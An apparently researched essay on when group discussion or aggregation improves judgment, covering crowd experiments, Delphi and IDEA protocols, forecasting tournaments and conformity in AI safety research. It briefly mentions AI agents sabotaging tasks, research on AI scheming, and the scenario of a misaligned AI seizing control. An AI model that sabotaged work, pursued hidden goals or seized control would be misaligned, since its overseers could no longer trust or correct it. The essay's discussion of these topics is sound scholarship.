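Groups sometimes improve their average estimate without talking. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put people into online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own.

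In the decentralised networks, where everyone had four neighbours, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers. The error fell in 12 of 13 trials. It barely changed in control groups, whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

If everyone gave equal weight to their neighbours' answers, this exchange would bring the answers closer together without changing the group's mean. The mean moved because people with larger errors tended to revise more, even when they were no further from their neighbours' average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people say 100, 140 and 150, for a mean of 130. If each moves halfway toward the average of the other two, the mean stays at 130. If the person who said 100 doesn't move but the other two do, the mean falls to 122.5.

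Other groups had a star-shaped network, in which one central person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the opposite side. The group thus depended heavily on one person's belief. Choosing someone with a good record would not have solved this problem, because accuracy on one type of question hardly predicted accuracy on another. Skill may be more stable among specialists working in their own field.

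A central person can sometimes improve a group's estimate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence tended to help when a few people had made enormous guesses, and to hurt when the guesses were spread more evenly. Enormous guesses inflate the mean, and a randomly chosen central person, who is unlikely to have made one, usually pulls it back down. Using the median could give much of the same protection without giving anyone extra influence.

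Almaatouq and colleagues also point out that influence can be concentrated in a meeting even when everyone hears everyone else, because some people talk more or persuade better. A talkative or persuasive member can have the same effect as the person at the centre of a star network.

### Answers that someone can prove

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose in their argumentative theory of reasoning that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. People judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's, so reasoning should work better among people who disagree than when one person reasons alone.

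The theory's best evidence comes from problems with a demonstrable answer, meaning that anyone who finds it can prove it using knowledge that everyone shares. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) gave such problems to visitors at science festivals in 11 French towns. In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

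Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is, a married person is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is a married person looking at her. The answer is yes either way, and anyone who hears this explanation can check it. Only 12 percent of people had the right answer after several minutes of silent thought, but 84 percent had it after talking with their neighbours.

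Across this problem and a similar arithmetic puzzle, only two of 13 groups had a correct majority before the discussion, and all 13 had one afterwards. The groups had between 22 and 212 members, so the benefit isn't confined to small meetings. These results are a serious problem for a general preference for aggregation, since a secret ballot without discussion would usually have failed.

Hearing the reason for a correct answer is more useful than seeing the answer alone. In an earlier experiment by Claidière, Emmanuel Trouche and Mercier, people who discussed a problem with their neighbours improved faster than people who could only look at their neighbours' answers.

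Groups can also find an answer that no member had at the start. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analysed 500 online discussions of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and people must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most people pick the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule.

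Average scores rose from 0.59 before discussion to 0.72 after it, on a scale where the usual mistake earns 0.5 and the right answer 1. In 44 percent of the groups where someone ended with the right answer, nobody had begun with it. Groups with more varied first answers improved more, and group size made no further difference once the researchers controlled for this variety. The researchers did not assign people to varied or uniform groups, so something else about the varied groups may have helped.

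Discussion had less consistent effects when people could only estimate the answer. When Mercier and Claidière asked how many lifts the Empire State Building has, the average answer improved in all six groups. When they asked how many goals teams scored at the 2010 football World Cup, individuals' errors nearly halved, but the average answer improved in two groups and got worse in two.

### Whether forecasts can be demonstrated

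Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, separates collective problem solving from estimation. Research on problem solving assumes that a best answer exists and that people usually adopt a colleague's solution when it works better than their own. Forecasters can't do this, because nobody can tell whose forecast is more accurate until the event happens.

Forecasts of unprecedented events are harder still. If one panellist says that a new technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years and another says 20 percent, neither can prove the other wrong. They have no similar cases to count, and, as with the generator, a single outcome will not show whose estimate was better. The correct answer about Linda spread because people who knew it could demonstrate it to the others. Without such proof, a poor argument made confidently may persuade the panel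 as much as a good one made hesitantly.

Parts of such a forecast can still be demonstrable. A panellist can show that a colleague has misread a document, or has given two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. Ines can produce the mechanic's invoice for the battery. Discussion is therefore likely to help more with the evidence and the arithmetic than with the final number. Breaking the forecast into stages may also help, but the group at the Obelisk knew roughly how many steps a floor has, whereas the probability of each stage of an unprecedented event may be as uncertain as the probability of the whole.

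### Language models as group members

Researchers have run similar experiments with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the Buenos Aires procedure for three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered alone and gave a short reason. One model from each company then joined a simulated chatroom, where the three exchanged messages of a few words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

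Groups of AI models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar and judged which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted. In both tasks, the answers they agreed on after discussion were more accurate than the averages of their first answers. Groups also detected sabotage by another AI agent more accurately than the models did separately. In the jar task, letting the models see one another's numbers without talking also improved accuracy, but less than discussion did.

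The models also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. The groups' combined forecast was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 cases. It was also about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. This was a good performance, since the models could not search for news and their training data ended before the draw for the tournament. But there is a long record of similar football matches to forecast from.

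The researchers also formed groups from three copies of one model in the jar and conference tasks. Discussion did not reliably improve these groups' judgments, and the researchers conclude that diversity helps make deliberation useful. However, in three of the four tasks, one company's model working alone beat the mixed groups. Google's model was best at jars and football and Anthropic's at judging papers, so someone choosing a single model in advance could easily have chosen badly.

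Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had found a similar but smaller effect using larger models. Groups of three models forecast 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model read the others' forecasts and reasons once, then updated its own forecast. The models did not have to agree, and the researchers took the median of their updated forecasts.

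When three different models had the same background information, updating their forecasts improved the group's score by about 4 percent, roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60.6 to 61.8 percent. Copies of one model did not improve. The evidence for the gain is not strong, because the researchers tested four arrangements without correcting for the number of tests, and with a standard correction the result would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold. The researchers also wanted to test whether models pool separate pieces of information, but they could not, because the extra information did not make even the first forecasts more accurate.

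Experiments with copies of the same model provide a clean test of an extreme case, in which all members of a group have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Studies of people can only compare more varied groups with less varied ones, because nobody can assemble a committee of three identical engineers. The experiments with copies support the view that members must differ in some way for discussion to help. This is relevant to a panel whose members all trained in the same place, although even they will have read and noticed different things.

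We can learn much less from the models about the social side of groupthink. They have no promotions or friendships to risk, so their success does not show that Ruth would speak up in front of Karl. Unlike human experts, they also agreed almost every time, including in all 600 discussions of conference papers. Because models learn from human writing, a resemblance between their discussions and ours is not fully independent evidence that discussion works.

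### How these experiments differ from those that found harm

Several features of an experiment could determine whether discussion, or the exchange of answers, improves a group's judgment:

| Experiment | Group size | Did members have to agree? | Question | Group's answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navajas and colleagues | 5 | Yes, but they could then differ in private | General knowledge | Better, when averaged over three or more groups |
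| Becker and colleagues, decentralised networks | 40 | No | Estimates from pictures | Slightly better |
| Mercier and Claidière, puzzles | 22 to 212 | They tried to, but wrote separate answers | Demonstrable | Much better |
| Lorenz and colleagues | 12 | No | Geography and crime | No significant change |
| Stasser and Titus | 4 | Yes | Choice with facts divided among members | Usually still wrong |

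Group size does not explain which groups succeeded. Groups of four did well in the chatrooms and badly with hidden profiles, while some of the largest groups solved the logic puzzles. Size may have more effect on who gets to speak. In the French crowds, people talked only to those around them, so the size of the crowd did not limit who could speak.

Having people answer privately first does not explain the difference either, since people in all five experiments formed a judgment before hearing from the others. Answering privately first does protect against plain conformity, as Deutsch and Gerard found, but it doesn't lead anyone to mention a fact missing from the discussion.

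Some direct evidence supports letting members continue to disagree. In Buenos Aires, averages of the revised private answers were more accurate overall than averages of the agreed ones, although this varied by question. This is a further reason to collect a private estimate from each member after a meeting.

The type of question seems to matter most, but an answer that is demonstrable in principle is not enough. The students in the hidden-profile experiment could have seen that candidate A was best if they had shared all his good points, whereas everyone who heard the puzzle about Linda already had all the facts. A panel forecasting an unprecedented event may have facts scattered among its members and no way to prove the final answer. Asking each member for evidence helps bring the facts together but cannot supply a proof, so if the panel still disagrees afterward, it should report the disagreement.

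## Field trials of structured ways to combine expert judgment

Experts on a panel can share evidence and still give separate answers. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining expert probabilities. The experts usually answer privately, take part in some controlled exchange, and then answer privately again, and a rule combines the second set of answers. Researchers have tested several such procedures against ordinary meetings, simple averages and one another. The largest tests took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence.

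### How the procedures work

RAND, an American research institute, devised the Delphi method in the late 1940s to collect expert opinion on subjects such as future technology. If the hospital used it, the five engineers would never meet. Each would send a facilitator an estimate with comments, and the facilitator would circulate all the estimates and comments without names. The engineers would then send new estimates, sometimes over several rounds, and the facilitator would report the median or mean of the final estimates.

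Delphi lets Ruth mention the log anonymously, so fear of Karl is much less likely to keep her quiet. She may still leave it out because she assumes everyone has read it, or lower her number because four colleagues sent lower ones. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that written comments are also a slow way to clear up a misunderstanding. They add that estimates often converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate, and that improving accuracy seems to require sharing people's reasons along with their numbers.

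The nominal group technique keeps the private estimates at the start and the end but adds a conversation between them. Ruth and Ines could connect the failed tests with the new battery in a minute. Nobody has to agree, so anyone the discussion doesn't persuade can keep their estimate. But Karl is in the room, and if Ruth doesn't dare to mention the log, her final 40 percent will be an unexplained outlier that has little effect on the median.

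The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines parts of both. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, lists its steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. A facilitator combines the estimates and shows the experts the results.
4. The experts discuss the question, with the facilitator moderating.
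5. Each gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these.

An expert estimating a probability gives a lower bound, then an upper bound, then a best estimate, so that the best estimate does not anchor the bounds. In the discussion, Ruth may have to admit that the 40 percent estimate is hers, so some of the pressure to conform remains. Her second estimate is anonymous, so she can stay at 40 percent without the others knowing.

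A prediction market, as Sunstein argued, deals with both fear and laziness, though it gives traders no reason to explain themselves. In a panel of five, Ruth might also find nobody willing to sell her a contract. One solution is a computer program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula. If people have bought y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, the price of a "yes" contract, as a fraction of what it pays out, is

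e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where a larger b makes the price move more slowly. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe play-money markets that used this formula with b set at 250. Contracts paid $100 and each trader started with $10,000. Buying 100 "yes" contracts at even odds raised the price from $50 to $59.87 and cost about $5,500. A lone trader with important private information could therefore spend more than half of the starting balance and move the group's probability by only ten points.

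### Laboratory comparisons

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed earlier studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi outperformed the simple combination of separate judgments in 12 studies and did worse in two, with two ties. It outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and did worse in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it was better than other structured procedures.

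The first of these scores is the greater problem for Solomon, because it suggests that exchanging information adds something that aggregation alone does not. However, a count of wins does not show how large they were, and Rowe and Wright warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original concept.

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested all four methods on the same ten factual questions. One question asked what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure in 1900 was 4.1 percent. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 per method, and most groups had four to six people. Eight specialists had ranked the methods in advance, and none expected meetings to beat any other method.

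Meetings had the largest average error, at 7.21 percentage points, compared with 7.07 for markets, 5.92 for nominal groups and 5.62 for Delphi, but the differences between the four were not statistically significant. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate overall than the plain average of its members' first estimates. Markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three questions and significantly more accurate on none. The experiment does not support Armstrong's earlier claim, quoted by Sunstein, that a structured way of combining independent forecasts is "invariably more accurate" than a traditional meeting.

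The experiment gave structured methods little opportunity to outperform meetings, though. The students had no boss, and Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge. They expected meetings to do worse in an organisation with a hierarchy, where members know different facts. With 11 groups per method, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between methods.

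The students liked nominal groups best and markets least. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while those who had agreed on an answer in a meeting were the least confident. A hospital may therefore not need its staff to agree on an estimate for them to trust it.

*Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which prediction markets and Delphi performed equally well on long-term forecasting problems.

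### IDEA in the tournament

Five university-based teams competed in the IARPA tournament by forecasting, for example, whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. The organisers judged them by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to each outcome, so lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the event happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.5 either way.

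Over four years, one team used IDEA with 150 participants, who worked in groups of about ten and answered at least some of 155 questions, mostly discussing them online. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants' scores improved between their first and second estimates. Participants who posted more comments and shared and read more sources also tended to be more accurate, although keen people might have forecast well anyway. No control group revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement could have come from participants reconsidering their answers.

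Discussion does not seem to have made the participants' errors so alike that it cancelled the gain in individual accuracy. This is the more important result for an organisation that will use only the combined estimate. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* describes the loss of independence as relatively modest and reports that better group accuracy made up for it. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that IDEA also did well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market, though some of the results were not statistically significant and the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

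These results are encouraging, but they come from volunteers who had little to gain by impressing one another. Hanea's group leaves open whether the results would hold among people who seek status or guard information, as those in companies and government departments often do.

In the IDEA data, participants' ranges became narrower after discussion, but people who gave narrow ranges were not reliably more accurate than people who gave wide ones. A panel chair who gives the most weight to the most confident member may therefore not get a more accurate estimate.

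### Forecasters alone and in teams

The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped to lead, won the tournament. It also ran the best available experiment on whether forecasters should talk to each other. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions.

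In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone, some to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some to join teams of up to 25 that shared news and argued on a website. Within each of these conditions, some people also had about 45 minutes of training. Team members each submitted their own probability and did not have to agree. In the second year, the researchers used smaller teams and dropped the condition in which people worked alone but saw others' forecasts.

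These are the average Brier scores of forecasters without training, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in teams | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

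Teams did better in both years, and Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results strongly contradict theorists who favour independence. Being in a team improved forecasters' scores by about 10 percent in a question's first week and 30 percent in its last, averaged over all five comparisons, with and without training. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from teammates sharing news as the event approached.

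These scores also measure individuals, not teams. As the dispute over the Zurich experiment showed, individual estimates can become more accurate while their average does not, so the table doesn't show whether a team's combined forecast beat that of an equally large group whose members didn't confer. Team members were also taught to explain their forecasts and criticise one another constructively, which an ordinary committee isn't.

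Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone could look skilled by picking easy questions or waiting until the outcome was nearly certain. When the researchers separated these choices from ability in their reanalysis, the benefits of teams and training shrank, mostly disappeared or in some cases reversed.

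In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are part of a forecaster's skill. The original analysis had also compared scores within each question, and the team effect had remained after controlling for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Mellers proposes a joint experiment with the critics in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

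Who is right depends partly on what the forecasts are for. An agency that watches a crisis for months benefits if teammates prompt one another to update. The hospital's engineers meet only once, so they would get only the disputed benefit, the one that remains when everyone forecasts at the same time.

The project's data also allow a test of groupthink. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed 982 forecasters and the text of the teams' discussions. Teams again beat individuals, and more cooperative teams beat less cooperative ones. Teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities also did well. The result on cooperation appears to conflict with Janis, who would have expected friendliness to be a risk, but success may have made teams friendlier, and these teams had no leader whose favourite plan they were protecting.

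Even good teams sometimes missed badly. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the usual rate for such events, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, roughly what they would have scored by forecasting 15 and 19 percent throughout. We can learn almost nothing about teams from a single miss.

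### Markets against polls

Prediction markets offer a stronger test of whether discussion helps, because traders compete without having to discuss anything. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), also from the Good Judgment Project, compared markets with polls in which forecasters stated probabilities, alone or in teams. More than 2,400 randomly assigned participants forecast 261 events.

Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets when the researchers favoured recent forecasts and people with good records, then adjusted the combined forecast, partly by extremizing it (moving it closer to 0% or 100%). According to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, team polls combined this way were the most accurate method tested. Their biggest advantage over markets came early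 in questions that stayed open for a long time.

Part of the markets' problem in the 2017 comparison was that people could trade only with one another. Atanasov and colleagues later compared such markets with ones run by the automatic trader, using 147 questions and more than 1,300 forecasters. The automatic trader produced more accurate prices, especially on questions that attracted few people. This makes it the better choice for a small panel that wants to use a market.

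They then matched this improved market against team polls on 136 questions, with both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, whom the project had selected from the top 2 percent in earlier seasons. The combined forecasts had these Brier scores:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of method. Superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 21 percent more accurate than those of ordinary crowds three times as large. The difference between markets and teams was not statistically significant. A simple average of the superforecasters' team forecasts beat the ordinary teams' forecasts by 15 percent, although the latter were combined using the more elaborate rule.

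The superforecasters had partly chosen their own method, so the right-hand column does not report a clean experiment. Still, the table gives little support to either Sunstein's hopes for markets or a general case for discussion, because skilled people had similar results whether they argued in teams or traded silently.

### From months to decades

All these tournament results depend on finding out who was right. Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions closed within 82 days. Forecasters saw their scores, and a team whose discussions had made it confident in a wrong answer would soon drop in the rankings. People asked about a catastrophe by 2100, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, get no such feedback.

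Several of the successful techniques also need a record of past answers. The rule that helped team polls beat markets gave the most accurate member of an ordinary team about 16 times the weight of a typical member, and the researchers used data from earlier seasons to decide how much to extremize. Nobody can calculate the weights or the amount of extremizing from forecasts about 2100. Traders in a market would have to wait decades for their money, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody who bet on it could collect.

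Private first estimates, the exchange of reasons and private final estimates are the parts that do not need a record, so a panel can use them on any question. The trials are less informative about how much these parts help when no news is about to arrive. The closest comparison in the table above is a question's first week, when the gain from teams was smallest.

Schneider and Schramm's trial with language models, in effect a two-round Delphi, also found a small gain. When three different models each received different background facts, the improvement was about as large as with shared facts, but too variable to distinguish from chance. The trial's questions also had answers within months.

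One partial remedy is a method, developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, in which experts also answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. The organisers then weight the experts by how well they do on these questions. Hanea and colleagues cite a review in which this weighting beat equal weighting in 54 of 73 professional panels. For the hospital, the organisers would ask the engineers about other generators whose failures are on record. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the test questions would have to be about smaller, more familiar events, and someone who forecasts those well may have no special insight into the larger one.

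## Evidence on conformity in AI safety communities

Many of the people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI work in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Critics, including some who work in the field, say that its researchers think too much alike. If so, a panel of safety researchers would have highly correlated errors, and aggregating their judgments or having them discuss the question would do little to correct those errors.

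### Shared books, funders and friends

Many leading researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings helped persuade them to join AI safety, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of work on the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was another common introduction. A mistake in these texts could skew the judgments of everyone who started from them in the same direction.

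Much of the funding for AI safety comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI, which discloses the funding.

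Staff move between the same organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests what the newest AI models can do, has hired people from leading AI companies and from groups affiliated with effective altruism. It began as a project of another non-profit, founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers also live and socialise together in London or around San Francisco. Someone who publicly criticises a colleague's research may therefore be criticising a friend or a future employer.

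Personal ties save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. But strangers are often best placed to notice a shared mistake. David Krueger, an AI professor, found that safety researchers outside universities tended to give three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

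Conformity may have influenced research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in it misguided and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But the publication Transformer also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work, so at least one major employer has moved against the trend.

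Transformer quotes researchers who use the word "groupthink" in a warning about research on scheming, where AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. The researchers say that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers and already expected very powerful AI soon. Those giving the warning fear that worried researchers will read too much into what AI systems do. That would be confirmation bias, which could affect researchers who had never met. Groupthink in Janis's sense also requires a wish for unanimity, and overlapping authorship is not evidence of that.

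*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of intellectual monoculture. The 2026 paper proposes that researchers share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can challenge a claim without first earning insiders' trust. The conditions found in the ethnography, like the ties that Transformer describes, could allow conformity to develop, but showing that it has developed would require evidence about what members believe and what they leave unsaid.

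### Members who stay silent

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher with several years' experience of effective altruism, reported in 2020 that other members had told her they shared her worries about the movement but had not voiced them publicly because they feared losing respect or funding.

In Cremer's explanation, effective altruists like to work with "value-aligned" people because people who share goals and methods waste less time arguing. Cremer often saw the term used but could not find it defined. Each grant or job offer that favours value-aligned people may be sensible, but over the years this preference fills the movement with people who have the same blind spots. Leaders fund and hire people who think as they do, while those who feel out of place leave or never join.

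On this account, the movement's admiration for intelligence makes criticism harder. A member puzzled by a respected leader's decision may have found a mistake or may not have understood the reasoning, so speaking up risks looking slow. Members welcome small criticisms as signs of critical thinking, but they take a challenge to a basic assumption as a sign that the critic does not belong. In a hospital like this, an engineer could safely correct Karl's arithmetic but would hesitate to question the whole method of testing generators.

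Both of Sunstein's reasons for silence appear here, the reputational one as fear of losing funding and the informational one as suspicion that the leader knows better.

Cremer's figures show more clearly that effective altruists hold similar views than that they are pressured to conform. In a 2019 survey, 81 percent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results, compared with 23 percent of philosophers in a separate survey. As Cremer acknowledges, effective altruists might be right. A movement devoted to getting the best results would also attract consequentialists even if nobody pressed members to agree.

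Such testimony cannot establish how common silence is. Five people who privately tell a critic that they are afraid to speak could be five of 20 members with a serious criticism, or five of 5,000. Silence could look more common than it is because people with a grievance are more likely to seek out a known critic, or less common because some people confide in nobody or have already left. Cremer presented the account as personal experience and asked for more data. An anonymous survey of a random sample of current and former members would be a better measure, especially if respondents were asked whether they had held back a specific criticism in the past year, and why.

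### Interviews with 17 experts

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer chose them "pseudo-randomly", favouring varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority, and ease of access. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

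When the interviewer asked about the community's mistakes, eight people called it too insular and four said its members did not think independently enough. Alex Turner, one of the four, was concerned about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Ole Jorgensen thought many people probably defer to others without realising it. The counts of eight and four are minimums, because the interviewer did not discuss every topic with everyone. The 13 people who did not mention independent thought may have agreed with the four, disagreed or had no opinion.

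The eight also meant different things by insularity. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics, a neighbouring field focused on present harms such as discrimination. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences or less jargon. Most of these complaints have little to do with suppressed dissent, since researchers can argue fiercely with each other and still ignore people outside their field.

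The experts disagreed about the community's mistakes. The most common complaint, made by nine people, was that the community relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger partly defended the older theoretical research, arguing that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Three people thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to such standard views.

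Senior people openly criticised their own field, which counts against a strong version of the charge of conformity. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR AI, said that the community had quite possibly harmed the world. But the founder of an organisation has less to fear from such criticism than a student applying for a first grant. The interviewer had also looked for varied opinions and asked people to answer without deferring to others, so the interviews may make the field look more divided than it usually is.

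*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured AI safety's isolation from AI ethics research on a larger scale than earlier work, using 6,442 papers in the two fields from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields.

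The divide is less complete than it appears from these figures, because 51 percent of those authors had published work matching keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work, and many of the safety authors in their sample probably have no connection to effective altruism. Co-authorship records also can't be used to tell whether co-authors keep doubts to themselves.

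### Disagreement within the field

Some researchers deny that the field is a monoculture. One who had worked at OpenAI said in a forum debate that they began working on safety before reading *Superintelligence* and that they disliked MIRI's approach. They brought a background in numerical methods and different intuitions about how imperfect systems behave. But they started working with Christiano and others at about the same time and learned a great deal from them, so their views did not develop independently for long. Another participant pointed out that many safety researchers, perhaps most, accept only parts of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued.

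Groups in the field also hold openly different views. People around MIRI and the forum LessWrong tend to think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. People at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research concentrate on practical safeguards and work with AI companies. Members of the research group Epoch have argued that advanced AI is further away, and will be easier to align with human values, than many safety researchers believe.

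In Zollman's simulations, researchers who saw less of one another's results sometimes kept considering a good option for longer. Separate camps could have the same effect in AI safety, provided that people can join an unpopular one without suffering too much for it. When one writer praised Epoch for having its own intellectual culture, several commenters discussed its arguments, but one found it hard to respect a safety organisation they considered so obviously wrong. Another said that Epoch's positions were mostly new combinations of ideas from the MIRI camp.

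Public argument is good evidence that a community's members don't all hold the same views, but weaker evidence that they have no shared blind spots. People can disagree strongly about when advanced AI will arrive while making the same assumption about what happens next.

Where members do agree, they may also have good reasons. Until recently, most academics dismissed worries about existential risk from AI as fringe, and past forecasts of AI progress have been too slow more often than too fast. A community that deferred to most academics would have abandoned its concerns too early.

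### Separating one's own view from other people's

Some effective altruists have tried to limit deference by changing how people report their beliefs. *Independent impressions* defines an independent impression as what a person would believe from their own reading of the evidence, including other people's reasons, without giving weight to the mere fact that others hold a view. The person's "all-things-considered" belief takes account of that fact too. The essay recommends that people keep track of both, say which one they are reporting, and act on the all-things-considered belief. One aim is to prevent information cascades.

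Suppose Ruth reports both her independent estimate of 40 percent and the 16 percent she believes after hearing her colleagues. The chair can then average the group's independent estimates, which avoids counting her colleagues' opinions twice, and ask her how she arrived at 40 percent.

One reader of the essay suggested that people also follow their independent impressions when choosing what to work on, so that the community's effort would reflect the full range of its members' views. Solomon argues similarly for dividing scientists among theories. The author replied that people differ in what they are good at, and that nobody can form a well-informed view on every question that matters to a career.

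The two beliefs are hard to keep separate. If a respected researcher says that advanced AI is five years away and gives technical reasons, a listener may attribute their agreement to those reasons when it comes mostly from the speaker's reputation. The listener has also heard only the reasons the speaker chose to mention. After years of such conversations, a panel's independent impressions will not be fully independent, even if everyone writes them down in private.

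*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* applies the same concern to "timelines", forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Its author suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out, and that everyone's knowledge might come from about ten people. Someone who hears the same date from 20 acquaintances would then think it much better supported than it is. It proposes that people name whoever they are deferring to.

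A survey of 91 forum users in October 2022 gave this suspicion some support. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that, when asked which people or sources they deferred to most, users most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The report puts Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views seemed to depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

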